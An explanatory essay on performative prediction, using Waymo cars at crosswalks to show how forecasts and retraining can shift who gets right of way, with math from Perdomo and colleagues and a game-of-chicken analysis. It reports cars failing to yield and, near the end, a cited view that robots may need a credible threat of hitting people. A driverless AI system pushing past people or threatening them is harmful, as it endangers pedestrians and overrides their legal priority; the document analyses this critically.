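# Performative prediction and the erosion of human right of way around AI

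## What it means for a forecast to cost people their right of way

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term in machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising. Machines that move among people, such as driverless cars and delivery robots, can make such predictions. The software forecasts what the people nearby will do, the machine moves accordingly, and the people react to its movement. If the software forecasts that they will give way, and the machine therefore keeps going, they may well give way, and after enough such meetings they may do it out of habit. Whether people can lose a priority that the law gives them in this way is an open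 question, with evidence on both sides.

In December 2024, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler published a column and a video about a crosswalk on his way to work in San Francisco. It had stripes but no beacon for pedestrians to flash. Fowler would take one step off the kerb, stop, and see whether an approaching Waymo (one of Alphabet's driverless taxis) would stop for him. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he tried this more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten. Lighter traffic, a second person beside him or a foot stuck out into the road helped only sometimes. The cars did stop when he darted into the street, which he had learned as a child not to do.

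Waymo explained that its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, as well as the speed and closeness of other vehicles. It added that one of its cars might not stop if the cars beside it don't.

A man takes one step and stands still. Software that treats forward motion as a sign of crossing has little evidence that he will cross, so it presumably forecasts that he will stay where he is. The car keeps its speed, and he stays because it is coming. By keeping its speed, the car helps make the forecast correct.

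Fowler's numbers come from one man at one crossing, with no matching count for human drivers. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, a commentary on the column, notes that many human drivers also seemed to go straight through, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. The episode makes the mechanism easy to see, but it can't establish that driverless cars took anything from pedestrians there.

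### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known version of this mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, which ruins a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit. Merton called the result of such prophecies a "reign of error", which is hard to end because the person who spread the rumour can cite the failed bank as proof of having been right all along.

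Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. Somebody believes something about another person, acts on the belief, and thereby makes it come true. The counterfactual test is whether changing only the belief would change the outcome. Suppose the software at the crossing had forecast that Fowler would walk. If the car would then have slowed and Fowler would have walked, the forecast that he would wait caused him to wait. Other people on the same kerb are checking their phones or looking out for a friend, and would have stayed put whatever the car did, so the forecast was accurate without causing them to wait. A recording would show the same thing in both cases, a person standing at the roadside while a car goes by.

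Biggs drops Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, and the crossing illustrates why. His example is a crowd that fights back after police attack it. There may be no clear answer to whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but one can still ask what it would have done had the police held back. Similarly, a pedestrian often plans to cross if the car slows and otherwise wait, so the forecasts "he will wait" and "he will cross" could each have come true.

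Biggs's account also requires at least one of those involved to misread what caused what, and the crossing fits this condition less neatly. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect everyone else to, but this is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy, since they all know why they do it. Fowler also knew why he was standing on the kerb. If anyone misreads the situation, it will be whoever later goes through the driving records and concludes that people at this crossing tend to wait. If nobody misreads it, the result is closer to a convention, which can still be a bad one for people on foot.

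A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely. Merton mentions this "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote; the usual term today is a self-defeating forecast. Epidemic warnings are the standard example. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections in which Covid-19 patients would far outnumber Britain's critical care beds. The government changed its strategy at once and brought in almost all of the measures the team recommended, which steered the epidemic away from the projected course. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) point out in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the projection described what would happen without stricter measures, so the measures did not prove it wrong. Only an unconditional prediction of the disaster could defeat itself in the strict sense.

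Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated a flat forecast using a textbook model of infection in which people cut their contacts when the forecast peak was high. With a fast enough response, the actual peak was about 12% lower than with no response. When people reacted to current infections instead, the drop was about 8%. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. This difference is useful, although the direction of the effect follows from the model's assumption that people calm an epidemic by heeding warnings. Something similar could happen at a crossing, where a car may keep someone on the kerb by sounding its horn when its software forecasts that they will step out.

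### Announcing a forecast and acting on one

The rumour about the bank worked because depositors heard it. A forecast also has its effect through an audience in a standard example from the machine-learning literature, described by Kehrenberg and colleagues. A navigation app shows drivers leaving a concert that a certain road is fastest, enough of them take it, and the road jams.

Nobody told Fowler what the car's software had forecast. He saw only a car that wasn't slowing down. The closer comparison is with the lending example that opens *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost helps cause the default. The applicant may never learn the rating, which affects them through the higher interest rate.

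When a car doesn't slow because its software forecasts that a pedestrian will wait, the pedestrian can prove the forecast wrong only by stepping in front of the car. A depositor who disbelieves a rumour about a bank, by contrast, can simply leave the money there. The makers of the forecast may not learn of a mistake either. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that when doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die, the patient dies, and the doctors get no sign if they were mistaken. At a crossing, the car's records show only one kind of error. If the software forecasts waiting and the person steps out, the car brakes hard and the error appears in the records. If the person waits but would have crossed had the car slowed, the records show no error. The formal theory of performative prediction starts from this dependence of the data on the model in use.

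### Who has priority, and who gets it

Legal right of way is mostly a duty on someone else. Traffic law specifies who must yield, and the other party has priority as a result. Fowler maintained that California law obliges drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the Waymos should be stopping. A Slashdot reader quoted the state's driver handbook, under which pedestrians have the right of way in marked and unmarked crosswalks and drivers must let them cross. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law, though it acknowledged room for improvement. Other readers argued about how much of a pedestrian has to be on the road before the duty begins, which is roughly what Fowler had been testing with the cars.

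De facto priority belongs to whoever goes first in practice, regardless of the rule. If Fowler had the law right, he had legal right of way on every attempt and de facto priority on about three in ten. Human drivers went through the same crosswalk, which suggests that the gap between legal and de facto priority did not begin with driverless cars. A driverless car that may keep going when the cars beside it do can continue a local habit it did not start. Koopman suggested that driverless cars could instead stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

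Yielding means giving way in one encounter. Deference is a habit of yielding to a kind of agent because one expects to have to. Fowler yielded many times, but he kept going back and stepping onto the crosswalk, so he had not begun to defer, although he wrote that the experience had taught his family to feel safer inside a driverless car than walking around it. Someone who defers would stay on the kerb whenever a Waymo was in sight, and so would never have appeared in Fowler's video. A tally of cars failing to stop for people in the crosswalk would therefore improve as more pedestrians deferred.

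Fowler compared life in San Francisco to a game of chicken with the cars. Game theorists use the name for any situation in which each side would rather go first, but both going is the worst outcome for both. The original has two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. At a crossing it looks like this:

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Collision: the worst outcome for both sides, and far worse for the pedestrian | Pedestrian crosses first; the passengers lose a few seconds |
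| **Pedestrian waits** | Car passes first; the pedestrian loses a few seconds | Nobody moves until one side starts again |

Each side does better to go if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will go. Neither can choose well without forecasting the other, so forecasts strongly influence who crosses first. How such games settle, and what a side gains by committing in advance, depends on more than the table shows. But the risks are clearly unequal, because a pedestrian who wrongly guesses that the car will wait can be injured or killed.

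### The claim in five links

Here, erosion of right of way means a lasting loss that the people affected did not choose, either of their priority in practice or of the norms that support it. The claim that machine forecasts cause this loss depends on five linked steps.

1. The machine's software forecasts that people will yield.
2. The machine acts on the forecast and takes priority.
3. People respond by yielding.
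4. Their responses enter the next round of training.
5. The habit of yielding lasts, or spreads to other places, people or machines.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's path. Making such forecasts doesn't necessarily take away people's right of way. The software may forecast that people will step out, and if designers require the car to stop for anyone on the crossing, a forecast that they will wait makes no difference.

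There is some evidence that Waymo's cars have become more likely to take priority. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had made it past the front of the car. Some months earlier, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had similarly reported that cars started to roll when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk. In these cases the pedestrian still went first, but with less room to spare. Ludwick attributed the assertiveness to a decision people at Waymo made to improve traffic flow, and did not describe it as something the cars had learned from pedestrians who waited.

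People may also decline to yield. Another Slashdot reader described a Waymo stuck at a three-way stop for at least five minutes while a crowd walked past it to a parking garage. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a car can do little about a large crowd that has already started walking.

The public record is most suggestive, and least complete, on the training link. Waymo once relied heavily on data from human driving but now values its driverless mileage far more. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which the company drives millions of miles a week, extracts the relevant data and retrains its models. Waymo also trains the cars in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. A pedestrian who waited for a car could therefore affect training both through the driving records and, if Waymo models its simulated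 pedestrians on those records, through the way the simulated pedestrians behave.

An automated evaluator, the Critic, flags undesirable driving, including breaches of traffic law, and the company then trains the driving software on improved alternatives, so the cycle does not simply copy what happened on the road. If the Critic were strict about crosswalks, it would flag the cases Fowler filmed, and retraining would make the cars stop more often. Neither post gives the Critic's standard for a person with one foot on the road.

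None of these episodes measures whether the habit of waiting lasts. Waymo can change how its cars drive with a software update. If the cars began to stop for them, people might soon drop the habit, or they might keep it and start waiting for every car.

Each part of this claim can be false even if the others are true. If people's responses never reach the training data, cars can still take priority and people can still form the habit of yielding, but the forecasting model isn't trained on the behavior its forecasts caused. If people yield and later go back to crossing as before, they have lost some time but haven't lost priority for good. Evidence that a car pushed through a crosswalk therefore supports only one part of the claim.

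Earlier vehicle research predicted the opposite, that people would take priority from cautious machines, because pedestrians can step out whenever they like if a car will always stop. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox use game theory to address the problem of vehicles that freeze among people. Waymo's cars were once a fair example of this caution. Bindley recalls them as the most polite drivers in San Francisco, waiting at stop signs for anyone who had arrived at the same moment. An article in Scientific American took the prediction further. In one scenario, pedestrians win the game of "crosswalk chicken", and riding in a driverless car becomes too slow to be worth the convenience. In another, cities respond with fences, barriers and new rules against people on foot, who then lose the priority they had gained.

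## How a forecast changes the data it is judged by

Engineers usually train a forecasting model on a fixed dataset and assume that the data it is used on will be similar. Once people react to the model, that assumption fails, because the next batch of data depends on which model the engineers deployed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built this dependence into the mathematics of machine learning, and later work on the subject mostly uses their definitions.

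"Performative Prediction" centers on the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, nobody is reacting to the model and ordinary machine learning applies.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a driverless car meets pedestrians one at a time. Its software has a single parameter f, the forecast probability that a pedestrian will yield. The car keeps going with probability f and slows otherwise. When it keeps going, 80% of pedestrians yield and the other 20% step out and make it brake. When it slows, 20% still wait. Pedestrians therefore yield with probability 0.2 + 0.6f, and this formula is the distribution map. The same people, with the same habits, yield 20% of the time to a car that always slows (f = 0) and 80% of the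 time to a car that always keeps going (f = 1).

Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where ℓ is the loss (the penalty for an error) and the data points z come from D(θ). For the car, let y be 1 if the pedestrian yields and 0 if not, and let the loss be the squared error (y − f)². This risk is hard to minimise because θ affects both the model's forecasts and the data used to judge them, and because the engineers generally don't know D(θ).

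Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any available model. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Stability is much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, engineers can test it with data from a single deployment, but to confirm that a model is optimal they would need to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

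### Retraining until nothing changes

When a model's accuracy slips, engineers usually retrain it on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this process, in which engineers deploy a model, observe the resulting data, find the model that fits those data best, deploy that one, and repeat. Under squared error, the best single forecast for a batch of encounters is the share of pedestrians who yielded. Each retraining therefore replaces the forecast f with 0.2 + 0.6f.

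If a car always slows and people yield 20% of the time, the first retrained forecast is 0.2. The car then keeps going in a fifth of encounters, and yielding rises to 32%. Retraining on that data gives a forecast of 0.32, which raises yielding to 39.2%. The next forecasts are 0.392, 0.435 and 0.461, and they eventually settle at 0.5, where half of the pedestrians yield and the forecast is exactly right. Yielding has risen from 20% to 50%, although the engineers were only trying to fit the forecast to the latest data.

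Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this whenever people's reaction is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Three constants make this precise:

- **ε, the sensitivity**, limits how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into another, counting both how much has to move and how far.
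- **β, the smoothness**, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change a little.
- **γ, the strong convexity**, is a minimum curvature. As the parameters vary, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ, so there is a single best model for any given data.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. This is because a change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as much, and a change in the data moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times as much. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

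In the yielding example, β and γ are both 2, so ε, at 0.6, is below the threshold γ/β of 1. A forecast of 0.2 is 0.3 away from the stable forecast of 0.5. Retraining shrinks that distance to 0.18, then to 0.108, and after seven retrainings it is below 0.01.

If the condition on ε fails, retraining may not lead to a single stable forecast. If people yielded exactly as often as forecast, ε would be 1 and every forecast would be stable, so retraining would confirm whatever number the engineers started with. If people instead yielded with probability 1 − f, a forecast of 0.2 would produce 80% yielding, the retrained forecast of 0.8 would produce 20%, and the two would alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can also fail if the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity, however weakly people react. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner,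 Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) reports the same threshold of γ/β for gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps instead of refitting it.

### The stable forecast can be the worst one

It would be natural to think that retraining at least makes the forecasts better. In the yielding example it makes them worse.

If a share p of pedestrians yield and the forecast is f, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable individual pedestrians are. It is largest when half of them yield and zero when they all do the same thing. The term (p − f)² measures miscalibration, the gap between the forecast and the actual share. Retraining reduces only the miscalibration because it treats the behaviour in the data as given, even though the model also affects how predictable pedestrians are.

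Putting p = 0.2 + 0.6f into the formula gives a performative risk of 0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f². The risk is 0.20 at f = 0, rises to a maximum of 0.25 at the stable forecast, f = 0.5, and falls back to 0.20 at f = 1. The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict what the next pedestrian will do.

The engineers could easily miss this. After the first deployment, with f = 0, the average error is 0.20. They calculate that a forecast of 0.2 would have had an error of only 0.16 on the same data, so they deploy it. People react, and the error rises to 0.232. The engineers retrain on the new data and again calculate an improvement, but after deployment the error rises to about 0.244. Meanwhile the gap between the forecast and the actual share keeps shrinking, so anyone who looks only at calibration will see steady progress.

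Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, where the forecast adds to the bias. The strength of the coin's original bias is μ, and the strength of the forecast's influence is ε. The stable model has the parameter μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has the larger parameter μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable forecast for the favoured side is 62.5%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the side comes up only 63.3% of the time. Despite this exaggeration, the optimal forecast has a lower expected error because it pushes the coin towards a more predictable outcome.

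They also proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This keeps the two close when ε is small. In the yielding example, however, the bound is 0.6, which rules out no forecast because every forecast from 0 to 1 is within 0.6 of the stable one.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that retraining can converge reliably to the model with the highest performative risk. In their example, the data always sit at εθ, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the only stable model is θ = 0. If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest risk. If ε is also below γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, which is less than 1, so θ converges to 0. The yielding example meets both conditions, since 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 1.

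Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears agreement from a small community and can't tell whether the ideas would seem reasonable elsewhere. They propose looking for the optimal model directly, for instance by first estimating how people react and then choosing the model with the lowest risk given that reaction. They also show that this search can become difficult above γ/(2β), where the performative risk can be shaped like a hill, as it is in the yielding example. Below that threshold, under an extra condition that the example meets, the risk is shaped like a bowl, and small downhill steps lead to the bottom.

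An optimal model can still be worse for pedestrians than a stable one. Suppose people are slightly more willing to wait, so that they yield with probability 0.25 + 0.6f. The performative risk becomes 0.25 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

| Probability of yielding | Forecast f | Share who yield | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6f | 0 | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
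| 0.2 + 0.6f | 0.5 (stable) | 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 + 0.6f | 1 | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 + 0.6f | 0 | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
| 0.25 + 0.6f | 0.625 (stable) | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0 | 0.2344 |
| 0.25 + 0.6f | 1 | 85% | 0.1275 | 0.0225 | 0.1500 |

The optimum is now f = 1, a car that always asserts itself, because people are then easiest to predict. Its forecast isn't accurate in the ordinary sense, since it gives yielding a probability of 1 and 15% of people don't yield. The loss doesn't inherently favour cars over pedestrians. If the base rate were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the optimal car would always slow. Squared error is lower at whichever extreme makes people more predictable, and here a shift of a few percentage points in people's habits determines which extreme that is.

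Ordinary retraining would lead away from this optimum. A car that always asserted itself would record 85% yielding, so its next forecast would be 0.85, then 0.76, and eventually 0.625. That is well below 85%, but still far above the 25% who yield to a car that always slows. A car could learn to always push through if its training minimised performative risk directly, unless the training method removed the incentive to steer people. Fybish and Susnjak, reviewing 84 works on performative prediction, describe a similar tension in which decision-makers may have to choose between accurate forecasts and good outcomes.

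*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates both solutions to concepts from game theory. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first, having worked out how the other will respond. A company would be making this kind of commitment if it programmed its cars always to keep going because it expected people to yield in response.

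A stable model can also be optimal. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a self-defeating traffic forecast, where predicting a slow journey makes people avoid the route and so speeds it up. To put numbers on their model, suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in sunshine and rain adds 10, but each minute the forecast rises above 30 keeps enough drivers away to save a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast for rainy days is 38 minutes, which is also optimal because the trip then takes 38 minutes and the error is zero. In their model, trips in the same weather don't vary randomly, so the only possible error is miscalibration, which retraining removes. At a crossing, by contrast, some pedestrians wait and others don't, and a car's behaviour changes the proportion who wait.

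### When the car acts on a cut-off

So far, the car's behaviour has changed gradually with the forecast. Engineers might prefer a simple rule, under which the car keeps going if f is at least 0.5 and slows otherwise. As before, 80% of pedestrians yield to a car that keeps going and 20% yield to one that slows. The distribution map is now a step function, with people yielding 20% of the time for any forecast below 0.5 and 80% of the time for any forecast of 0.5 or more.

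If the first forecast is 0.4, the car always slows, 20% of pedestrians yield, and retraining gives 0.2. If the first forecast is 0.6, the car always keeps going, 80% yield, and retraining gives 0.8. Both 0.2 and 0.8 are stable, so further retraining changes nothing. Both are also optimal, because their performative risk of 0.16 is the lowest any forecast can reach under this rule. But pedestrians go first 80% of the time when the forecast is 0.2 and 20% of the time when it is 0.8.

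A test of accuracy can't show which of these is better, because each would pass it while shaping who goes first. The outcome depends on the first forecast, which might depend on something as incidental as where the first training data came from. If the engineers had collected the data on a street where few people wanted to cross, the first forecast could easily have been above 0.5. Fybish and Susnjak list dependence on the starting point among the criticisms of repeated retraining.

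The data would not reveal the alternative either, because a fleet that has settled at 0.2 never keeps going, so its records don't show how people respond to a car that does. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage, meaning that data from a single model generally don't show how outcomes would change if the forecasts were different. They mention a possible remedy for the lending example, making the forecast of default depend explicitly on the interest rate. The equivalent for a car would be two forecasts, 80% if it keeps going and 20% if it slows. Both would stay correct whichever rule the car followed, and somebody would have to decide openly who goes first. But to learn both numbers, the engineers would need records of the car keeping going and of it slowing.

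Cut-offs are common outside traffic. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that level. A tiny change in a prediction can therefore produce a large change in the outcome, which violates an assumption of the convergence theorem.

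If people react against a forecast and their reaction switches at a cut-off, there may be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining on the latest data then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo found that it helps to retrain on the whole record instead of the latest batch. In this example, the forecasts then settle close to one half, which is the optimum.

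They then proved a much more general result, which needs no assumption about how people react. Suppose engineers use a "no-regret" learning method, meaning that over time its average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the engineers pick at random among all the models the method produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture generates. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced the number of deployments needed to find such a mixture. That number now grows only with the logarithm of the required precision and roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year.

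These advances help with the problem of endless retraining, but not with deciding who should go first at a crossing. Under the cut-off rule, a fleet in which half the cars used the forecast 0.2 and half used 0.8 would count as a stable mixture, and so would any other split between the two. Pedestrians could therefore yield anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time under a stable mixture.

### What the theory assumes about people

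The original theorem assumes that people's reactions are smooth and weak. Farina and Perdomo call these restrictions "patently false in practice", though necessary in theory. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that once reactions are strong enough for εβ/γ to exceed 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters, since a computer could search the whole range if there were only one forecast to set.

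Other work changes how the theory measures people's reactions. In the original version, people respond to the model's parameters, which pedestrians never see. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe alternatives in which people respond only to the model's outputs, so two models with identical forecasts produce identical data. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) instead measures the shift in the data by how much it changes the prediction errors. In another variant, each person's outcome depends only on the forecast about that person. This assumption may suit a lone pedestrian, but people in a group often step out because someone else has.

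The original framework also leaves out memory, which is a more serious omission for the question of lasting habits. It assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, regardless of what happened in between. The theory also does not specify how long people take to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may need years to adapt to a bank's model. A pedestrian does not react to the average of a month's driving on the first day, so a pedestrian's habits probably depend on earlier encounters too.

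*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory by letting the new data depend on both the current model and the current state of the population. Its framework also covers groups that adapt at different speeds, such as daily commuters and occasional visitors at a crossing. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still converges.

Adding a simple form of memory to the yielding example slows the change but makes little difference to where it ends up. Suppose that only half of the pedestrians adjust to the car's behaviour in each round and the rest carry on as before. Starting from a forecast of 0.2, yielding rises to 26%, 30.8% and 34.6%, and still approaches 50%. If the company then reprogrammed its cars to always slow, yielding would fall to 35%, 27.5% and 23.75%, and eventually return to 20%.

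So this kind of memory delays people's return to their old habits but doesn't prevent it. The same is true wherever the long-run data depend only on the model in use and not on the starting point, an assumption that makes convergence easier to prove. In such a population, erosion, meaning a lasting loss, can't happen unless the assertive model stays in use. A model of erosion would need people's reactions to depend permanently on the past. For example, pedestrians who had given up trying to cross in front of driverless cars might never discover that the cars had started to stop.

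Farina and Perdomo's work on no-regret methods lets the data depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models, and still guarantees a sequence of models whose average error is about as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But this comparison uses the data that actually arose. If years of assertive driving had made people defer, the guarantee would still hold, but it would compare the models on the behaviour of people who had learned to defer.

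Real crossings also change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. A new bus stop, bad weather or a police campaign against speeding could all affect how often people wait. In earlier models with memory, the company's past deployments were still the only cause of change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines people's reaction to the model with outside influences that vary over time, so it compares a model with a moving target instead of a single best solution.

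Several companies usually share the same streets. Pedestrians who learn to wait for one firm's cars may then wait for another's, so each firm's data depend on the other's software. Earlier results for several companies required their combined influence to be small, which becomes harder to satisfy as more companies join. Farina and Perdomo removed this condition for companies that all use no-regret methods, again by accepting a mixture of models. Fybish and Susnjak describe another extension, close to driving, in which the software learns a policy for acting and the surroundings change in response.

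Few measurements exist to test any of this theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a real distribution map, meaning the data that resulted from deploying each of a range of models. Collecting one would be slow and expensive, and in some settings unethical, since people would have to live with the worse models too. Most experiments therefore combine real data with an assumed reaction. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used credit records and a formula for how applicants change their details to get a better score.

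Nobody can therefore look up the right value for actual pedestrians to replace the 0.6 in the yielding example. The number is large if people nearly always wait for a car that keeps going and nearly always walk in front of one that slows, and small if they mostly ignore what the car does. It would be negative if assertive driving provoked people into stepping out. The realistic value depends on what each side expects the other to do when both want to go first.

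## Who gives way in a game of Chicken

Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, and we measure each outcome in seconds lost. Whoever yields loses 5 seconds, even if both yield. Whoever goes while the other yields loses nothing. If both go, they crash, which is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds. That figure is absurdly low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and more realistic figures come later.

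| Pedestrian's cost, car's cost | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 5 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the car is going to go, the pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting and 100 by stepping out, and so should wait. If the pedestrian is going to wait, the car loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by yielding, and so should go. The car going and the pedestrian waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives another equilibrium, in which the pedestrian goes and the car yields. Game theorists call these equilibria "pure" because neither side chooses at random.

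The game also has a "mixed" equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the other side goes with probability q, a side that goes loses 100q seconds on average, while a side that yields always loses 5. These losses are equal when q is 0.05, so if each side goes 5% of the time, neither can gain by changing. Both go in one in 400 encounters, and both yield in about 90%. Each side loses 5 seconds on average, the same as if it always yielded.

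A right-of-way rule avoids this outcome by picking out one of the pure equilibria, but the payoffs would support the opposite rule equally well. Where drivers habitually go first and pedestrians wait, a lone pedestrian who insists on their legal right of way risks a crash to save 5 seconds. A shift in who goes first in practice could therefore last even if most pedestrians disliked it, because no individual would gain by defying it.

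### How sure a car has to be

Let p be the car's forecast probability that the pedestrian will yield. The car loses 100(1 − p) seconds on average by going and 5 seconds by yielding, so it should go when p is above 95%. More generally, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from yielding to the loss from a clash.

In the earlier retraining example, 80% of pedestrians yielded to a car that kept going. That is well below the 95% threshold, so a car that would crash the other 20% of the time should slow down. But the car in that example braked when people stepped out. If a late, hard stop delays the car by 10 seconds, the threshold falls to 50%. Good brakes therefore let a car keep going on a much weaker forecast, because it can usually still stop if the pedestrian doesn't yield.

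A pedestrian has less room for error. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, suggest that people would normally value avoiding a collision at something like millions of seconds of their time. If the value is one million seconds, a pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car will yield is above 99.9995%.

These thresholds can determine where retraining ends up. Return to a crash cost of 100 seconds, and suppose that pedestrians know how often the car goes. They will all wait if it goes more than 5% of the time. Now take a first forecast that 50% of people will yield, and compare two cars:

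- A car that goes with probability equal to its forecast goes half the time. Everyone waits, the retrained forecast is 100%, and from then on the car always goes.
- A car that goes only when its forecast is above 95% slows down. Everyone crosses, the retrained forecast is 0%, and from then on the car always yields.

Real pedestrians vary in hurry and boldness, so their response would be less abrupt. But the two cars started with the same forecast about the same people, and who lost priority depended on the rule for acting on it.

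### Throwing away the steering wheel

So far, both sides have chosen at the same time. If one side can commit first, by convincing the other that it won't yield, the other does best to give way. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) mentions the classic example of a driver who rips off the steering wheel in full view of the opponent. This works only because the driver can no longer swerve and the opponent knows it.

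The side that commits first is the Stackelberg leader, and the other is the follower. If the car commits to going, the pedestrian's best reply is to wait, and the car loses no time. If the car commits to yielding, the pedestrian goes and the car loses 5 seconds. A car programmed only to minimize its own delay would therefore commit to going.

The player who moves first can get priority in practice without having the legal right of way. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an earlier model of cyclists at Norwegian zebra crossings. The cyclist can yield, ride across, or dismount and walk, and drivers have to stop only for a cyclist who has dismounted. In the model, the cyclist moves first, and the only stable result is that the cyclist rides across and the driver yields. The driver has the legal right of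 way but would rather lose a little time than hit somebody.

Software could make a driverless car an unusually good leader. A human driver's resolve is hard to read and varies from day to day, whereas a whole fleet can follow the same rule at every crossing, and people can learn it. Most developers have instead used software to commit their cars to yielding. Camara and Fox write that driverless vehicles typically have a low-level safety system that stops them when a laser sensor detects anything within a short distance. This can leave them stuck among people, which is known as the "freezing robot problem". They conclude that such vehicles may need to maintain a credible threat of hitting people, or of imposing some smaller penalty on them, so that pedestrians sometimes get out of the way.

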